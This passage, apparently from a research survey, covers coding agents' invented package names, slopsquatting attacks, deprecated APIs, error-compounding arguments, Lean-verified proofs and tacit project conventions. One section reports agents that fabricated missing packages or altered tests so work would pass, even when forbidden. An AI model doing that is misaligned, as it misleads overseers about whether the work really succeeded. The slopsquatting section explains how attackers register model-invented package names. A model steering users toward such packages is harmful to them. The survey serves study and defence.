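A coding agent that tries to install `huggingface-cli` gets an error if the package does not exist, and can then look for the right name. This should remove many invented names before anyone sees the code. Churilov left agents out, and no one appears to have measured how often a current agent that can install, compile and search still leaves an invented package in its finished work. Several studies cover parts of the question.

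In *Slopsquatting*, a brief for the security company Trend Micro, Park compared models from early 2025 with agents from the same period. Park took the ten web-development tasks on which the models had invented the most packages and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented about half as many package names as the models alone. Cursor, which Park had connected to web search and up-to-date documentation, invented fewer still, but it did invent some. The test was small and perhaps unusually hard. The task topics included "WaveSocket", and Park also gives "wave + socket" as an example of how agents build non-existent names, so some of the invented names may have come from the prompts.

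A larger study, *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,398 recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent and found that 43.9% contained at least one call to something that did not exist in the environment. Many of these calls used a wrong file path. Missing modules and packages accounted for 24.5% of these calls, and missing functions and similar names for 17.5%. In one run, for example, the agent tried to import `env` from a module that offered only `Env`. About four fifths of the runs in the sample had failed, which raises the overall figure, but 32.3% of the successful runs also contained such a call. Some of the missing packages may be real ones that were not installed.

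Agents usually recovered from these errors, typically after three steps. In 30.3% of the cases the researchers traced, though, the agent never retried successfully and failed the task. The team then built a tool that checks names and paths before a command runs and warns the agent if any are missing. On 79 tasks, it reduced running time by 15.8% but left the success rate about the same. Ordinary error messages had apparently been enough to prevent most lasting damage, though the agents lost some time.

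Agents also have fewer chances to invent a package than the rates for single answers might suggest, because they rarely add new ones. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new package to a project.

An agent can also respond to a failed installation by writing the missing package itself. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built four small projects that each required a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server. SetupX, an agent running Qwen3.5 Plus, had to get the projects working. In all 16 runs without a rule against it, the agent created a fake package or altered the tests to make them pass. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt explicitly prohibited this. In a simpler agent that Matter built, a direct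 rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem prevented this in all 16 runs. The models had not invented these packages, which were supposed to exist. But an agent that had invented a package would see a similar error message, and a fake package would hide the mistake from the tests in the same way.

### Outdated names and misused functions

Models also use names that were once correct. Developers often mark an old function as deprecated, meaning that it still works but programmers should stop using it, and a later version of the software may remove it. The training data contains years of code written for the old version, so a model may well be more likely to produce the old name than the new one. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries (collections of ready-made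 code, usually distributed as packages).

These errors have been more common in tests than invented packages. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests models on writing code for a stated version of a Python library, and even the leading models of the time succeeded on only 48% to 51% of tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, on 300 tasks, and each model used deprecated libraries in 49 to 102 cases. Retrieved documentation and automatic checks reduced the range to 31 to 48 cases.

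Access to the right information doesn't always solve the problem. One task in *GitChameleon 2.0* required a mathematical function that is found in different libraries depending on the version, and a coding assistant failed the task even though it could search the internet. *When LLMs Lag Behind* warns that a model may not follow supplied documentation that conflicts with its training.

A third kind of error is using a real, current function wrongly, as in the program that checked for the Caps Lock key with the number for the letter T. Choosing the wrong version of a real package is similar. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that 2.46% of the package versions that agents introduced had an already public vulnerability, compared with about 1.6% of those that people introduced.

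The usual checks catch some of these errors much better than others.

| Error | Does a registry lookup catch it? | Does a compiler or type checker catch it? | Does a test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package that never existed | Yes, unless somebody has since registered the name | Yes | Yes, unless a fake package stands in for it |
| Function that never existed, in a real package | No | Usually | Yes, if the test reaches that line |
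| Function that the project's version lacks | No | Usually, if it checks against that version | Yes, if it runs that line with that version |
| Deprecated function that still works | No | At most with a warning | Usually not |
| Real function used wrongly | No | Only if the types of data don't match | Only if the test checks the affected result |

When the error comes to light also depends on the programming language. A Java or Rust compiler rejects an unknown function before the program starts. Python normally looks up the function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so a wrong name in rarely used code can go unnoticed for months unless a separate checking tool finds it.

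Code can pass a test even though it calls a deprecated function. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on converting code to a different version of its libraries, using tasks where both a current function and a deprecated one would work. The method that did best at using current functions solved 80.49% of the tasks when either function was acceptable, but only 50.00% when the current one was required. In about 30% of the tasks, then, its code worked but relied on a function that a later version may remove.

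### Slopsquatting

An invented package name can become a security risk because anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm. An attacker asks models for code, collects the packages they invent, and registers one of the names with harmful code inside. When a model later recommends that package to somebody else, the installation succeeds and the harmful code can run. Park credits Seth Larson with the term for this attack, slopsquatting. It works best with names that models invent repeatedly, and the simplest defence, checking that the package exists, does not stop it.

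Lanyado tested the idea by publishing a harmless package named `huggingface-cli`, and Willison reports 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download new packages, so the number of people a model had misled is unknown. People can also spread an invented name by copying it, without a model generating it again. According to the security company Aikido, the non-existent package `react-codeshift` appeared in a set of instructions for coding agents that people copied into 237 repositories. After a researcher registered the name to prevent an attacker from using it, the package still received a couple of downloads a day.

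Such registrations are rare so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. The list of shared names was accidentally public during that time. People registered the names on it no more often than the others, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect from the exposure. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already removed.

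### Training a model not to invent names

Further training can make a model invent fewer package names, but it can also make its code worse. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on answers that contained only real packages. For one of them, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the rate of invented package names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its success rate on a standard set of programming exercises also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

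Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, aimed for a more precise change. They began with 20 prompts that had led models to name both real and invented packages. The model answers a prompt, and software looks up each package name in a copy of the PyPI list. Training then treats three groups of tokens differently, with a combined penalty of

L = 1.00 × L(real packages) + 1.25 × L(invented packages) + 1.00 × L(all other text)

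The first and last terms are the ordinary next-token penalty. They make the real packages more probable and keep the rest of the model's writing close to what it was. The middle term makes the invented names less probable. In its simplest form it is log(1 + r), where r is the name's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model. At the start r is 1 and the penalty is 0.69. Once the name has become ten times less probable, the penalty is about 0.10, and the term has little further effect on the model. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues.

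One request was for a framework that supported WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting Python programs to web servers. The original model recommended packages named `wsgi` and `asgi`, which did not exist. It apparently took the names from the request. During training, the probabilities of these two names fell almost to zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose from near zero to near one.

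The rate of invented packages fell from 21.23% to 2.56% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.75% to 6.13% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on programming exercises rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. In the smaller model, only rewarding real names or only penalising invented ones left the rate at about 12%. The test prompts were rewordings of the 20 original prompts, so the results show that the improvement holds for reworded prompts, but not that it extends to new subjects.

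The method also has the limits of a registry lookup. If an attacker registers an invented name before training begins, the software counts it as real and the training makes the model recommend it more often. A real name can still be a poor recommendation, such as `wsgiref`, which nobody needs to install because it comes with Python. The lookup also doesn't show whether the code uses a package correctly.

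## Are the errors a general limit of predicting the next token?

A model writes an invented package name the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time. Some researchers argue that this method, or the training behind it, has limits that better models will not overcome. If they are right, models will keep making the mistakes described in the previous sections, and long programs will always contain some. Different researchers attribute the limits to the length of the text, a lack of planning, a tendency to give common answers, or facts that appear only once in the training data.

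### Do small errors add up?

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. On a slide for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models of this kind "are doomed". Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

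P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, a 200-token function is correct 82% of the time, but a 2,000-token file is correct only 13.5% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that at this rate the chance that the text is correct halves about every 700 tokens.

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that includes the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in an interview. Miranda lists two more assumptions, that e is the same at every position and that a text never recovers from an error.

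Errors in code tend to come in groups. Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong on average, but the wrong tokens come in runs of twenty because one mistake about a date format spoils a whole block. Then only about one in ten 2,000-token files contains an error. The error rate can also fall as the model gets more of the project's code to imitate, or rise as the model loses track of a long conversation.

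What matters most is whether the model can recover from a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the usual form of the calculation counts an answer as right only if it matches one particular text token for token. But a program can be written correctly in many ways, for example with a variable named `total` or `sum`. By LeCun's own definition, a token is fatal only if no correct answer can follow it. A model that has to deliver its first draft may produce many fatal tokens, but one that can reason before it answers, or edit a file afterwards, produces far fewer because it can correct a wrong line after writing it.

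Miranda suggests describing such a system as a chain with two states, on track and off track, with some chance of getting back on track at every step. If an agent goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.02, it is on track about 95% of the time, however long the text is.

One error might also lead to more. A model is pretrained on text that people wrote, so after its own first mistake it has to continue a kind of text it has rarely seen. This objection is weaker for models trained with reinforcement learning on tests, because they also train on their own attempts, including some in which they made a mistake and fixed it.

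### What a checker does to the arithmetic

Even if all of LeCun's assumptions hold, a checker raises the chance of a correct result. In an example with the same 2,000 tokens and the same e of 0.001, the model writes the text in ten parts of 200 tokens. A program checks each part perfectly, and the model gets up to three independent attempts at it. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819. All three fail with probability 0.181³, or about 0.006, so each part succeeds with probability 0.994. All ten parts are correct with probability 0.994¹⁰, or about 94%. On average, the model writes only about a fifth more text than in a single pass.

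The other rows of the table change one condition at a time.

| Procedure | Chance that the whole text is right |
|---|---|
| One pass, no checker | 13.5% |
| Up to three attempts at the whole text, perfect checker | 35% |
| Ten parts, up to three attempts at each, perfect checker | 94% |
| Ten parts, but the checker misses a fifth of the faulty attempts | 63% |
| Ten parts, but the checker misses half of the faulty attempts | 35% |
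| Ten parts, perfect checker, but half of the first failures recur on every attempt | 38% |

Ordinary software meets none of the favourable conditions fully. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so they miss faults. Attempts are not independent, since a model often invents the same package name each time it receives the same prompt. Parts that are correct on their own can also fail when combined. For example, one function may return a date as text while the next expects a different data type, and testing each function separately will not reveal the mismatch.

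Still, the example shows why length alone is a poor predictor of whether a model's work will be right. The model and its error rate are the same in the first and third rows.

### Can next-token training teach planning?

Bachmann and Nagarajan consider the compounding argument superficial because it assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and makes only occasional mistakes. A program that checks the output and backtracks could deal with those. They look instead for tasks where training fails, so that the model predicts badly from the start.

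Their example is a map on which several roads leave one town. Each passes through a few villages and ends, and no two meet again. The model receives the starting town, a destination and a list of all the stretches of road in random order, and must write out the places along the right road. An easy method is to start at the destination and work backwards, since only one stretch leads into each place.

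Ordinary training makes this method hard to learn. When a model practises predicting a token, it is given the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. It can then predict the third village by looking up the stretch that begins at the second, without using the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every place except the first village after the start, where the model has to pick the right road.

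By then, the rest of the route provides no more training signal. The model must discover a whole chain of backward steps using only feedback on whether the first village was right, and a chain with a single wrong step does no better than a guess. If there are ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations works, and the feedback doesn't show whether the model is getting closer.

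Models trained on 200,000 maps learned the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did no better than chance, choosing the right road about 20% of the time when there were five. When the researchers supplied a random first village, most of the models followed that road to its end almost every time, wherever it led. The failure occurred in GPT-2, in a small model trained from scratch, and in Mamba, which has a different architecture.

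In the same paper, models that learned to write the route backwards solved the task, although they still predicted one token at a time. Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier maps. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing but changed the training data, placing a piece of the later route near the beginning as a goal, and one version solved longer routes. The failure therefore came from having to commit to the first step before working out the rest.

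Current models seldom have to do that. They can write out their reasoning first, and a coding agent can revise the first line of a file after writing the last. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work in which multi-step tasks become learnable once the training text includes the intermediate steps. The missing `#include` lines in C++ seem to be the same problem, because the top of the file depends on code further down. But many programs need the same few lines, which makes them easier to anticipate, and at least one newer model rarely gets them wrong.

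The weaker claim that pretraining offers little practice in reconsidering a design still holds, because public code mostly shows finished programs without the plans their programmers discarded. This could explain why the model never gave up its first approach to the stress marks, though a single conversation can't establish the cause.

### Does a model prefer the common answer to the right one?

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought to make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found this effect. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was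 the same.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to Bayes' rule, which says how to combine evidence with prior expectations:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is how common the answer is in general. A model can prefer common answers and still get an uncommon one right when the evidence is strong. Suppose, with made-up figures, that public code contains `get_orders` a hundred times as often as `load_orders`, but the project uses `load_orders`. If a comment in the code favours `load_orders` by 20 to 1, the odds are still 5 to 1 for the wrong name, and the model would choose the right one only about 17% of the time. If the model has opened the file that defines the function, the evidence might favour `load_orders` by 10,000 to 1, and the model would choose it about 99% of the time.

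Several of the mistakes that Tufano and colleagues collected happened in much the same way. Alphabetical order is common for lists, and `__global` resembles names in more familiar languages. Programmers make such slips too when they type from habit.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so the gap between 51% and 13% is weak evidence of how large the effect is today. An agent can also avoid the effect by writing a few lines of code to decode the cipher, which work equally well on likely and unlikely messages. But models still tend to fill gaps with whatever is usual. Underspecified work has many gaps, and the usual choice is often right, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

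### What can a model know about a fact it saw once?

The most mathematically rigorous argument concerns rare facts, and Kalai and Vempala first made it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They proved that, under certain conditions, a calibrated model must state falsehoods at some minimum rate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that about 80% of the statements it assigns an 80% probability are true. Calibration is normally desirable, and pretraining encourages it.

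*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result. It considers facts without any pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, which nobody can work out from other dates. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once in the data. It is useful because, as Alan Turing proposed, the share of things seen once is a good estimate of how often something new will turn up. If 200 of 1,000 recorded function calls are to functions that appear only once in the record, about one in five further calls will be to a function that isn't in the record.

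Leaving out some small correction terms, the bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining alone. This minimum gets closer to 20% as the number of examples and the number of plausible wrong answers grow.

This bound applies to any method that learns the distribution of such facts from examples and then answers from memory, whether or not it generates text one token at a time. However, *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the earlier result, notes that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound sets no limit once there is enough training text. Names in software are also less arbitrary than birthdays because programmers follow naming schemes, so a model can guess some of them correctly.

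The bound does not apply when a model looks the fact up or answers "I don't know." Looking facts up is essential in a private repository, because the company's function names and decisions appear in no public training data, so no amount of pretraining would supply them.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely answer "I don't know" because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". At 10% confidence, guessing has an expected score of 0.1 points and abstaining scores 0, so even an unlikely guess does better on average than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. A model should then abstain at 50% confidence, where guessing has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and answer at 90% confidence, where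 the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

Coding benchmarks have the same fault. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that stops to ask which warning the maintainers want scores zero, as does one that submits the wrong warning. Developers could change this scoring without changing how models generate text.

### Two very long proofs

In 2026, AI agents produced some of the longest correct texts ever written. They wrote them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted.

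The first was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents translated a known proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, generating about six billion tokens. If LeCun's formula applied to all those tokens, even a 50% chance of success would have required a fatal error in no more than about one token in nine billion.

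The agents made mistakes far more often than that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces passages from their reasoning. One agent cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, wrote "Wrong side!" and redid the calculation. Another used the name `Gamma`, which had two meanings in the code it had loaded. Lean rejected the file with the message "Ambiguous term", and the agent switched to an unambiguous name. A third approved a false lemma (an intermediate statement) after arguing for it in general terms. Another agent then found a counterexample by computing one case, before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

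The agents needed more than a checker. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements and their dependencies. Because Prove2Me checks each proof separately, the team afterwards rebuilt the whole collection as one project, which was a full-size version of checking that ten correct parts also fit together. The build would have failed if any part had relied on an unproved assumption.

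Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the agents used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long. Their head start was a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas from the first project. They shared their work through an ordinary database, and a grader checked each submission.

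The other proof concerns groups, which describe symmetry mathematically, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in some 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how its staff directed dozens of agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents worked from an initial plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the kernel checked every logical step.

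The work also exposed errors in the human proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious, and the team had to resolve them. Errors had evidently accumulated in a long human text too, and reviewers had missed them for decades.

These projects show that a system that generates text token by token can produce a very long correct result. They didn't test the claim about a single pass, because nobody asked a model to write 13 million lines from beginning to end without a check.

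Mathematics is also unusually well suited to automated checking. In the Fermat project, a person had written the goal in one line, and another program confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. Even then, the checker itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one outside Lean's kernel that let a nonsensical proof pass if the proof also relied on the compiler.

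### What the checker leaves out

The Fermat proof is correct, but its code has the familiar faults. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. The kernel does not check for duplication or ease of maintenance, and neither was part of the agents' goal. The agents might have written tidier code if someone had asked for it.

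More goes wrong when the checker is weaker. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a 100,000-line compiler in early 2026, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents had large collections of tests but no proof checker. Carlini spent most of the effort on those tests and found that they had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solved the wrong problem.

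The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler, GCC, compile most of the files and used the new compiler for only a random few. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in those few files. In effect, this split one long text into parts that the agents could check separately.

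The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of most test collections. But new features often broke old ones, the programs it produced ran slowly, and Carlini judged the compiler's own code well below what an expert would write. Stronger models have appeared since, so these particular faults may be out of date. As in the table, the result gets worse as the checker misses more.

Some requirements have no checker. If the checker in the worked example misses every fault, the ten-part procedure accepts each first attempt, and the chance of a correct text falls back to 13.5%. Extra attempts don't help, because there is no way to tell a good one from a bad one. A second model can review the work, as the agents reviewed one another's lemmas. It may well catch a faulty argument, but it can't catch a departure from a requirement that neither model has seen.

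One such requirement is the staff's agreement over lunch to leave telephone numbers out of exports. An agent that includes the telephone number column breaks this requirement, but not because it predicts tokens. A new colleague who missed the lunch would also include the column unless they asked.

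## Do models break project conventions because nobody wrote them down?

Knowledge that people use without stating it, like the staff's agreement about telephone numbers, is usually called tacit knowledge. If models break project conventions mainly because this knowledge is missing from their input, writing it down should prevent most of the mistakes. But if models also break rules they have just read, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

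### What people know without saying it

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands of strangers but usually can't say how. He had earlier used the example of a cyclist who starts to fall to the right and steers to the right, so that the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. Most cyclists can't state this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

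Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that there are three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they want to keep it secret, don't realise that someone else lacks it, or have never found the time. Somatic tacit knowledge is a skill of the body, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which takes a sense of how drivers and cyclists in that place deal with one another.

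People could in principle write down all relational knowledge, but they don't know in advance which parts a newcomer will need. The decision about telephone numbers is an example, and one sentence would record it. Scientists can also describe a bodily skill such as balancing, and an engineer could use the description to build a machine that balances, but such skills hardly matter for writing code. Collective knowledge is harder to record, and Collins doubted that anyone could write it down in full, because applying a rule requires knowing how the community applies it. For example, a project can tell contributors to "list notable changes in the changelog", but deciding whether a reworded error message is notable takes some familiarity with the software's users.

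The computer scientist Peter Naur applied a similar idea to software in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how a new requirement fits in.

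In Naur's main example, the team that wrote a compiler handed it to a second team to extend. The second team had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the first team, but several times it proposed additions that bypassed facilities already in the design, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The first team noticed immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. This is one anecdote, but it resembles the case of the model that wrote a second prompt viewer for a project that already had one. It also shows that experienced people can have the relevant text and fail to use it.

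### Four grades of project knowledge

A programmer's knowledge of a project can be sorted into four grades by how hard it is for a model to access. The table shows what to expect in each grade if models break conventions because they lack knowledge.

| Where the knowledge is | Example | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Written and in front of the model | A rule in a context file, which the agent loads at the start | Almost no violations |
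| Written but not looked for | A rule in a contribution guide that the agent could open | Violations until the agent opens the guide, then almost none |
| Inferable from the code, though never stated | A precaution that the existing code takes before a certain operation | Frequent violations, which stop once someone states the convention |
| Held only by people | The decision about telephone numbers | Violations by even the best model, until someone tells it |

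Rules in the model's context provide the clearest test, because the model can't be missing the knowledge. The middle two rows are harder to tell apart in practice. A comment may include the reason for a precaution in one function but not the rule that new functions must take it too.

### Two patches that passed their tests

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two patches that show the difference between a rule that is written down and one that a programmer has to infer.

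The first is for Jinja, a Python package that fills templates such as web pages with data. The task was to add an option to `groupby`, a function that sorts items into groups, so that it could ignore the difference between capital and lowercase letters. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote the option, added tests in two files, and updated the description inside the function, noting the version in which the behaviour changed. The patch passed all 171 functional checks, but it lacked an entry in `CHANGES.rst`, the project's list of changes, which Jinja's contribution guide requires.

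The task description did not mention the changelog, but the guide did, so the convention was written down. The model may have noted the version because earlier contributors had done so in the file it was editing. The changelog is a separate file, and the code works without it.

The second patch is for Tiktoken, a package that splits text into tokens. One common text format represents some characters, including many emoji, with a pair of codes called surrogates, and badly converted text can contain one surrogate without the other. Tiktoken's encoder, written in Rust, can't process such text, so the Python function that calls it catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. A comment in the code explains why.

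DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add an option that encodes long texts in overlapping windows. The task description required it to keep the repair of malformed text when encoding without windows, and it did. Its code for the windowed option calls the Rust encoder directly and skips the repair. The patch passed all 18 functional checks but failed a separate check with malformed text.

No document says that every new use of the encoder needs the repair, but the information was available in the existing code and its comment, which are in the file that the new option had to change. A programmer with what Naur calls a theory of the program would know that the repair exists because of a limit in the encoder, and so is needed wherever Python code calls the encoder. The model kept the repair where the task mentioned it but did not add it to the new code.

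### What changes when someone writes the rules down

He et al. built RepoNorm, a tool that collects a project's conventions before anyone assigns a task. It searches guides, settings and other documents for stated rules, and a language model records each rule with its scope and exceptions. It also proposes unstated rules based on patterns in the code and looks for counterexamples to them.

For example, the Jinja functions that pick the first or a random item from a list both return an "undefined" value if the list is empty. RepoNorm first generated the rule that every function that reduces a list to one value does this. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. The tool therefore narrowed the rule to functions that select an item, which also include `last`, `min` and `max`. This produced a written convention without a Jinja developer having to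 state it.

RepoNorm saves the rules as text pages, sorted by the files they apply to. In the experiment, agents attempted 121 tasks from six Python repositories, with and without these pages. The researchers had separately compiled 160 conventions relevant to the tasks and written automatic checks for them. For each task, they calculated the share of checkable conventions that the patch followed, then averaged these shares across tasks. All figures in the table are percentages, first without the pages and then with them.

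| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conventions | 65.6 → 72.6 | 63.9 → 68.7 | 57.6 → 63.4 |
| Contribution rules (tests, documentation, changelog, style) | 33.8 → 49.2 | 32.2 → 43.4 | 25.3 → 33.3 |
| Conventions about the program's behaviour | 96.5 → 96.0 | 94.8 → 93.8 | 87.6 → 90.3 |
| Conventions the task description left out | 52.1 → 61.3 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 43.4 → 49.7 |
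| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5 → 68.6 | 44.6 → 52.1 | 30.6 → 36.4 |
| Tasks that passed and kept every convention | 3.3 → 8.3 | 2.5 → 5.0 | 0.8 → 1.7 |

Relative to the starting values, compliance rose by 7% to 11% overall and by 32% to 45% for contribution rules, but the gains in percentage points were smaller. Even with the pages, the models broke at least half of the contribution rules, and at most 10 of the 121 patches both worked and followed every convention. None of the increases in working code was statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

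Models already followed nearly all the conventions that affect how the program behaves. They mostly neglected the work that goes with a change, such as documentation and changelog entries, where the written rules helped most. Giving models general documentation about how the code works instead of the rules made no consistent difference to compliance.

RepoNorm's pages fully covered only 35 of the 160 conventions and partly covered another 28, so the agents still lacked a complete statement of most rules. The agents also chose which pages to open. The remaining violations therefore don't show that they ignored what they read. The experiment does show that supplying some of the missing rules prevents some of the violations, though doing so used about a third more tokens. All three models tested were small and inexpensive.

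### Conventions that exist only in the code

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a lack of tacit knowledge is the root cause of agents' poor results in specialised projects. In its tests, the agent OpenHands, running DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of programming tasks from such projects. Giving the agent the source code of every function that a correct solution depends on raised that rate by only about a fifth. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code made little further difference.

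In one task, the agent had to set up a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The system converts each question and passage into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Another part of the project puts every question into a standard template before converting it, and the passages must go into the same template for the numbers to match properly. Nothing in the code states this, and the agent converted the passages without the template.

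The agent also did not register its connection to a language model in the shared directory where other parts of the project look it up, so those parts would fall back to a default model without reporting an error. The agent's code ran but failed every test. Its recorded reasoning showed no suspicion that anything was missing.

In PRAXIS, an agent tries to learn such conventions through practice. Software removes the body of an existing function, the agent writes a replacement, and the software runs both versions on the same inputs. If the results differ, the agent revises its version, up to three times. It then writes short notes on what it had not known. When an agent later opens or edits related code, the relevant notes appear with the file. With these notes, the share of solved tasks rose from 19.1% to 32.1%.

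Jiang and colleagues use "tacit knowledge" more broadly than Polanyi did. A program recovered these conventions from the code and wrote them out as notes, so they were relational knowledge at most. Two engineers examined 75 of the notes and classified about a third as business rules and most of the rest as ways of using the project's own functions or handling errors.

Practice may also matter less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers took the notes directly from the source code, without practice, the agent solved 27.5% of the tasks. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from reading the code systematically and showing the agent the results at the right moment. The benefit varied widely between models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus's rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

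Showing a model more of a project's code doesn't prevent every mistake that looks like ignorance of the project. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) looked for places where new code doesn't fit the software around it, such as a setting that the code reads but nobody has defined. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, write 336 pieces of code for ten open-source projects. Their detectors found 67 such failures. Among the standard checks, type checkers caught two of these, and tests and security scanners caught none.

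The models received four different amounts of context.

| What the model received | Pieces of code | Failures | Undefined settings among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task description only | 96 | 8 | 4 |
| Also 2 to 5 files from the same folder | 96 | 17 | 2 |
| Also 10 files that a search rated as similar | 72 | 24 | 6 |
| Also the 5 to 15 files that matter for the task | 72 | 18 | 0 |

Undefined settings disappeared when the model had the right files, as expected if missing knowledge caused them, but the total number of faults did not fall. The largest group, with 29 cases, consisted mainly of faults that can be avoided without knowing the project, such as a function declared to return a value that sometimes returns nothing. The comparison is rough because one model attempted 24 of the tasks with only the two smaller amounts of context.

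The two researchers also ran their detectors on 43 public repositories of AI-generated code and reported 1,152 failures. That figure is less reliable because the largest group, 474 cases, concerns packages, and the detector can flag real Python packages such as PyYAML as invented, the same mistake that Churilov had to correct.

### Rules in plain view

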